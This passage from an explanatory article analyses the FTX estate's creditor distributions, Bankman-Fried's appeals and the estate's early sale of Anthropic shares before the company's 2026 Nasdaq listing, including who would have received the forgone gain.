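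### Five distributions

The estate began paying creditors in February 2025, starting with "convenience" claims (those of up to $50,000). SolanaFloor gives the amounts of the first four distributions, and FTX (2026) announced the fifth.

| Distribution | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | $1.2 billion |
| May 2025 | $5.0 billion |
| September 2025 | $1.6 billion |
| March 2026 | $2.2 billion |
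| July 2026 | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $10.9 billion |

After the July payment, customers of both FTX.com and the American exchange had received 105% of their claims, according to Unchained. Lenders of cryptocurrency and other unsecured creditors had received 103%, and holders of convenience claims 120%. FTX.com customers had received only 96% before that payment, so they waited more than three and a half years to recover even what their accounts were worth on the date of the bankruptcy petition.

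Customers were also still owed most of their interest. At 9% a year, interest from November 2022 to May 2025, when the estate made its first large payment, comes to about 23% of a claim, and customers had so far received 5%. These percentages cover only claims that the estate has accepted from people who have passed its identity checks. The estate was still working through disputed claims in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

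FTX's preferred shareholders were due their first payment on 29 May 2026, before FTX.com customers had received 100% of their claims. Shareholders are normally paid after creditors, but this money came separately, from assets that prosecutors had seized from Bankman-Fried and his companies. The plan reserved part of the proceeds, up to $230 million, for the preferred shareholders.

When the estate sold its Anthropic shares, it expected to distribute $14.5 billion to $16.3 billion, of which the proceeds supplied between 8% and 9%. The proceeds equal about 12% of the $10.9 billion in distributions it had announced by July 2026. White's statement in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that the investment "substantially helped" to fund repayment is fair, but creditors did not depend on it to recover their petition-date claims. Without the shares, the estate's forecast would have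 been $13.2 billion to $15.0 billion, still more than the roughly $11.2 billion in claims it expected to accept. The proceeds therefore mainly affected how much interest creditors would get.

### Why 105% can buy fewer coins

The customer with one bitcoin had a convenience claim and received 120% of $16,900, or about $20,300. Bitcoin traded at around $95,000 when the estate made its first payments in February 2025, so the money was enough to buy roughly a fifth of a bitcoin. A customer who had kept $16,900 in cash on the exchange also received about $20,300.

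Some customers objected that being paid in cash made them miss the rise in prices, as Bankman-Fried has pointed out in court filings. Their complaint was reasonable, since they had chosen to own bitcoin and FTX had told them they did. But when FTX filed for bankruptcy, FTX.com held only about 0.1% of the bitcoin its customers believed it was holding for them. The estate could not pass on a gain in coins it didn't have, and paying bitcoin holders at 2025 prices would have taken money from customers who had held cash. Valuing every claim on one date divided the loss in proportion to what each account was worth when the exchange failed.

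### The claim that FTX could have repaid everyone

Bankman-Fried maintains that FTX's assets always exceeded its liabilities and that it collapsed only because too many customers withdrew at once. At his trial, he testified that Alameda had about $10 billion more in assets than in debts, even after counting the $8 billion it owed FTX. On appeal, he cited Anthropic as an example of a sound investment. According to Courthouse News, he argued that his $500 million stake would come to be worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion.

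His own testimony weakens the argument. In November 2022 he posted on Twitter that FTX's assets were "fine", and he told the jury that he deleted the post when Alameda's surplus fell from nearly $10 billion to slightly above zero. At the price he had paid, the Anthropic shares would then have covered about 6% of an $8 billion shortfall, and only if he had found a buyer for a large private holding within days.

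Judge Lewis Kaplan, who presided over the trial, did not let the jury hear what the investments were worth by then. Bankman-Fried was charged with taking customers' money by deceiving them, and in Kaplan's view that crime was complete as soon as the money moved to Alameda, whether the investments later made or lost money. Kaplan also barred the defence from arguing that Bankman-Fried had meant to pay customers back, and told jurors that depriving people of their money through deceit was fraud "even if only for a period of time".

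On 12 June 2026, three appeal judges unanimously upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, his 25-year sentence and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. Parker (2026), in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, wrote that whether the assets gained value "is irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud". The panel relied heavily on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that prosecutors need not prove that a defendant meant to leave the victim worse off.

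Bankman-Fried had a better point when he complained that it was unfair for prosecutors to tell the jury customers had lost their money for good, while he could not present evidence that they might get it back. The appeal judges did not decide whether Kaplan had let prosecutors go too far, but held that the other evidence of guilt was too strong for such a mistake to justify a new trial.

On 10 September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take up that issue. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* describes two questions in his petition: whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a case of this kind, and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutionally large fine. The government's response was due on 16 November, and as of late October the court had not set a date to decide whether to hear the case.

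Kaplan had already refused a separate new-trial request on 28 April. Bankman-Fried said he had found three new witnesses, but ABC News' *Judge denies Sam Bankman-Fried new trial after financial fraud conviction* (2026) reported that Kaplan found Bankman-Fried had known about them well before the trial. One of them, the former FTX engineer Nishad Singh, had testified for the prosecution. Kaplan's order also bars Bankman-Fried from making a similar request again, according to DL News' *Judge dismisses SBF ‘facts,’ new trial request in scathing order*. Bankman-Fried has also applied for a presidential pardon, though the type he requested takes effect only after a sentence ends.

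### What the FTX shares were worth after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering at $83 each. At that price the FTX shares, about 445 million after the split, were worth $37.0 billion. The estate had sold them for the equivalent of $3 each, so the price had risen almost 28-fold in about two and a half years.

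| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the FTX shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $37.0 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $32.9 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $47.4 billion |
| 3 December, during trading | $119.68 | $53.3 billion |

Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). But they had opened higher, at $111.50, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported, so anyone who bought at the opening had a loss by the close. Within days the shares fell below the offer price. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reported the rebound that followed. The latest price, $119.68, comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic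 Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), which calls it a closing price but appeared about three hours before the market closed.

The FTX estate held 7.84% of Anthropic in January 2024, but by November 2026 the company had issued or promised far more stock. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of those outstanding at the listing, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion. The FTX shares would have been about 3.4% of that. A much larger figure for their value, $117.6 billion, has also circulated, but it comes from multiplying the original 7.84% by a valuation of $1.5 trillion, without accounting for the added stock.

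Even 3.4% is too high a percentage to apply to the $1.5 trillion valuation, which includes shares Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. Before the listing, Grigera Naón reported that a price of $78 per share would value the company at roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 17.9 billion shares, including those not yet issued. The FTX shares were 2.5% of that total, and 2.5% of $1.5 trillion is $37.5 billion, close to the $37.0 billion obtained by multiplying the number of FTX shares by their price.

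The same method corrects the sums reported for individual buyers. The FTX shares Jane Street bought would have been worth about $2.8 billion at the offer price if it had kept them all, far less than the $35 billion reported in some headlines.

### Whether the estate sold too early

In November 2026 Bankman-Fried told *The New York Times* that he was frustrated by the sale and criticised the managers who had taken over FTX. At the offer price, those managers had given up $35.6 billion by selling. The buyers paid $30 a share, which was the going price in early 2024, although Grigera Naón writes that they got the shares at "firesale prices".

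Hardly anyone expected such a rise, and Bankman-Fried did not either. His lawyers wrote his appeal before the *Kousisis* ruling of May 2025, and he had strong reason at the time to make his investments look good. The highest value they gave for the Anthropic stake was $1.4 billion, 5% more than the estate had received.

If the estate had turned down $30 a share in 2024, it might well have accepted a higher offer in 2025 rather than wait until 2026. At $50.50, the conversion price in Amazon's later notes, all the FTX shares would have brought in about $2.25 billion. That is $0.9 billion more than the estate received, a real loss to creditors but a small fraction of $35.6 billion. To make the full gain, the managers would have had to keep turning down large profits.

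Holding the shares until the listing would not have guaranteed the estate $37 billion in cash. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for several months after a company lists. The FTX shares also equalled about 40% of all the stock sold in the offering, and selling that many more at once would probably have lowered the price.

The creditors' need for cash is a less convincing defence of the sale. They had waited a long time, and some had lost their savings. But Bloomberg had put the estate's cash at $6.4 billion in early 2024, slightly more than the estate paid out in its first two distributions combined. The estate could have kept the Anthropic shares to fund a later payment without delaying the early ones. Waiting would still have cost about $120 million a year in interest on $1.34 billion of unpaid claims.

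Risk was a better reason to sell. The shares were in one private company, in a field where a competitor's next model could change the company's prospects. They also made up nearly a tenth of what the estate expected to distribute. The managers' duty was to recover money for people who had never agreed to invest in Anthropic. If the company had failed, creditors would have borne most of the loss, but the plan limited what they could gain if it succeeded.

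That reasoning fits the first sale better than the second. After March 2024 the remaining third of the shares was worth about $452 million, or roughly 3% of the expected total. Keeping it would have been a gamble, but by its own forecast the estate could have lost all of it and still repaid creditors' petition-date claims. At the offer price that third would have been worth $12.5 billion, more than all the customer and other claims the estate expected to accept.

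### Who would have received the gain

Under the plan's order of payment, most of the $35.6 billion would have gone to shareholders rather than customers. Creditors would first have received the rest of their interest, about $2 billion if they were short by about 18% of $11.2 billion in claims. The CFTC would then have received its $4 billion, which it had promised to pass on to victims. Customers and other creditors might therefore have received about $6 billion more, or a sixth of the gain. After the remaining tax claim, nearly $29 billion would have been left for shareholders.

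Bankman-Fried was a major shareholder in both FTX and Alameda, but the government could have pursued any money that reached him until he had paid the $11.02 billion forfeiture. The managers had written the plan assuming that ordinary shareholders would get nothing, so a surplus this large would probably have sent all sides back to court. Customers would have had far more reason to revive their February 2024 claim to own the Anthropic shares, and winning would have given them the whole gain.
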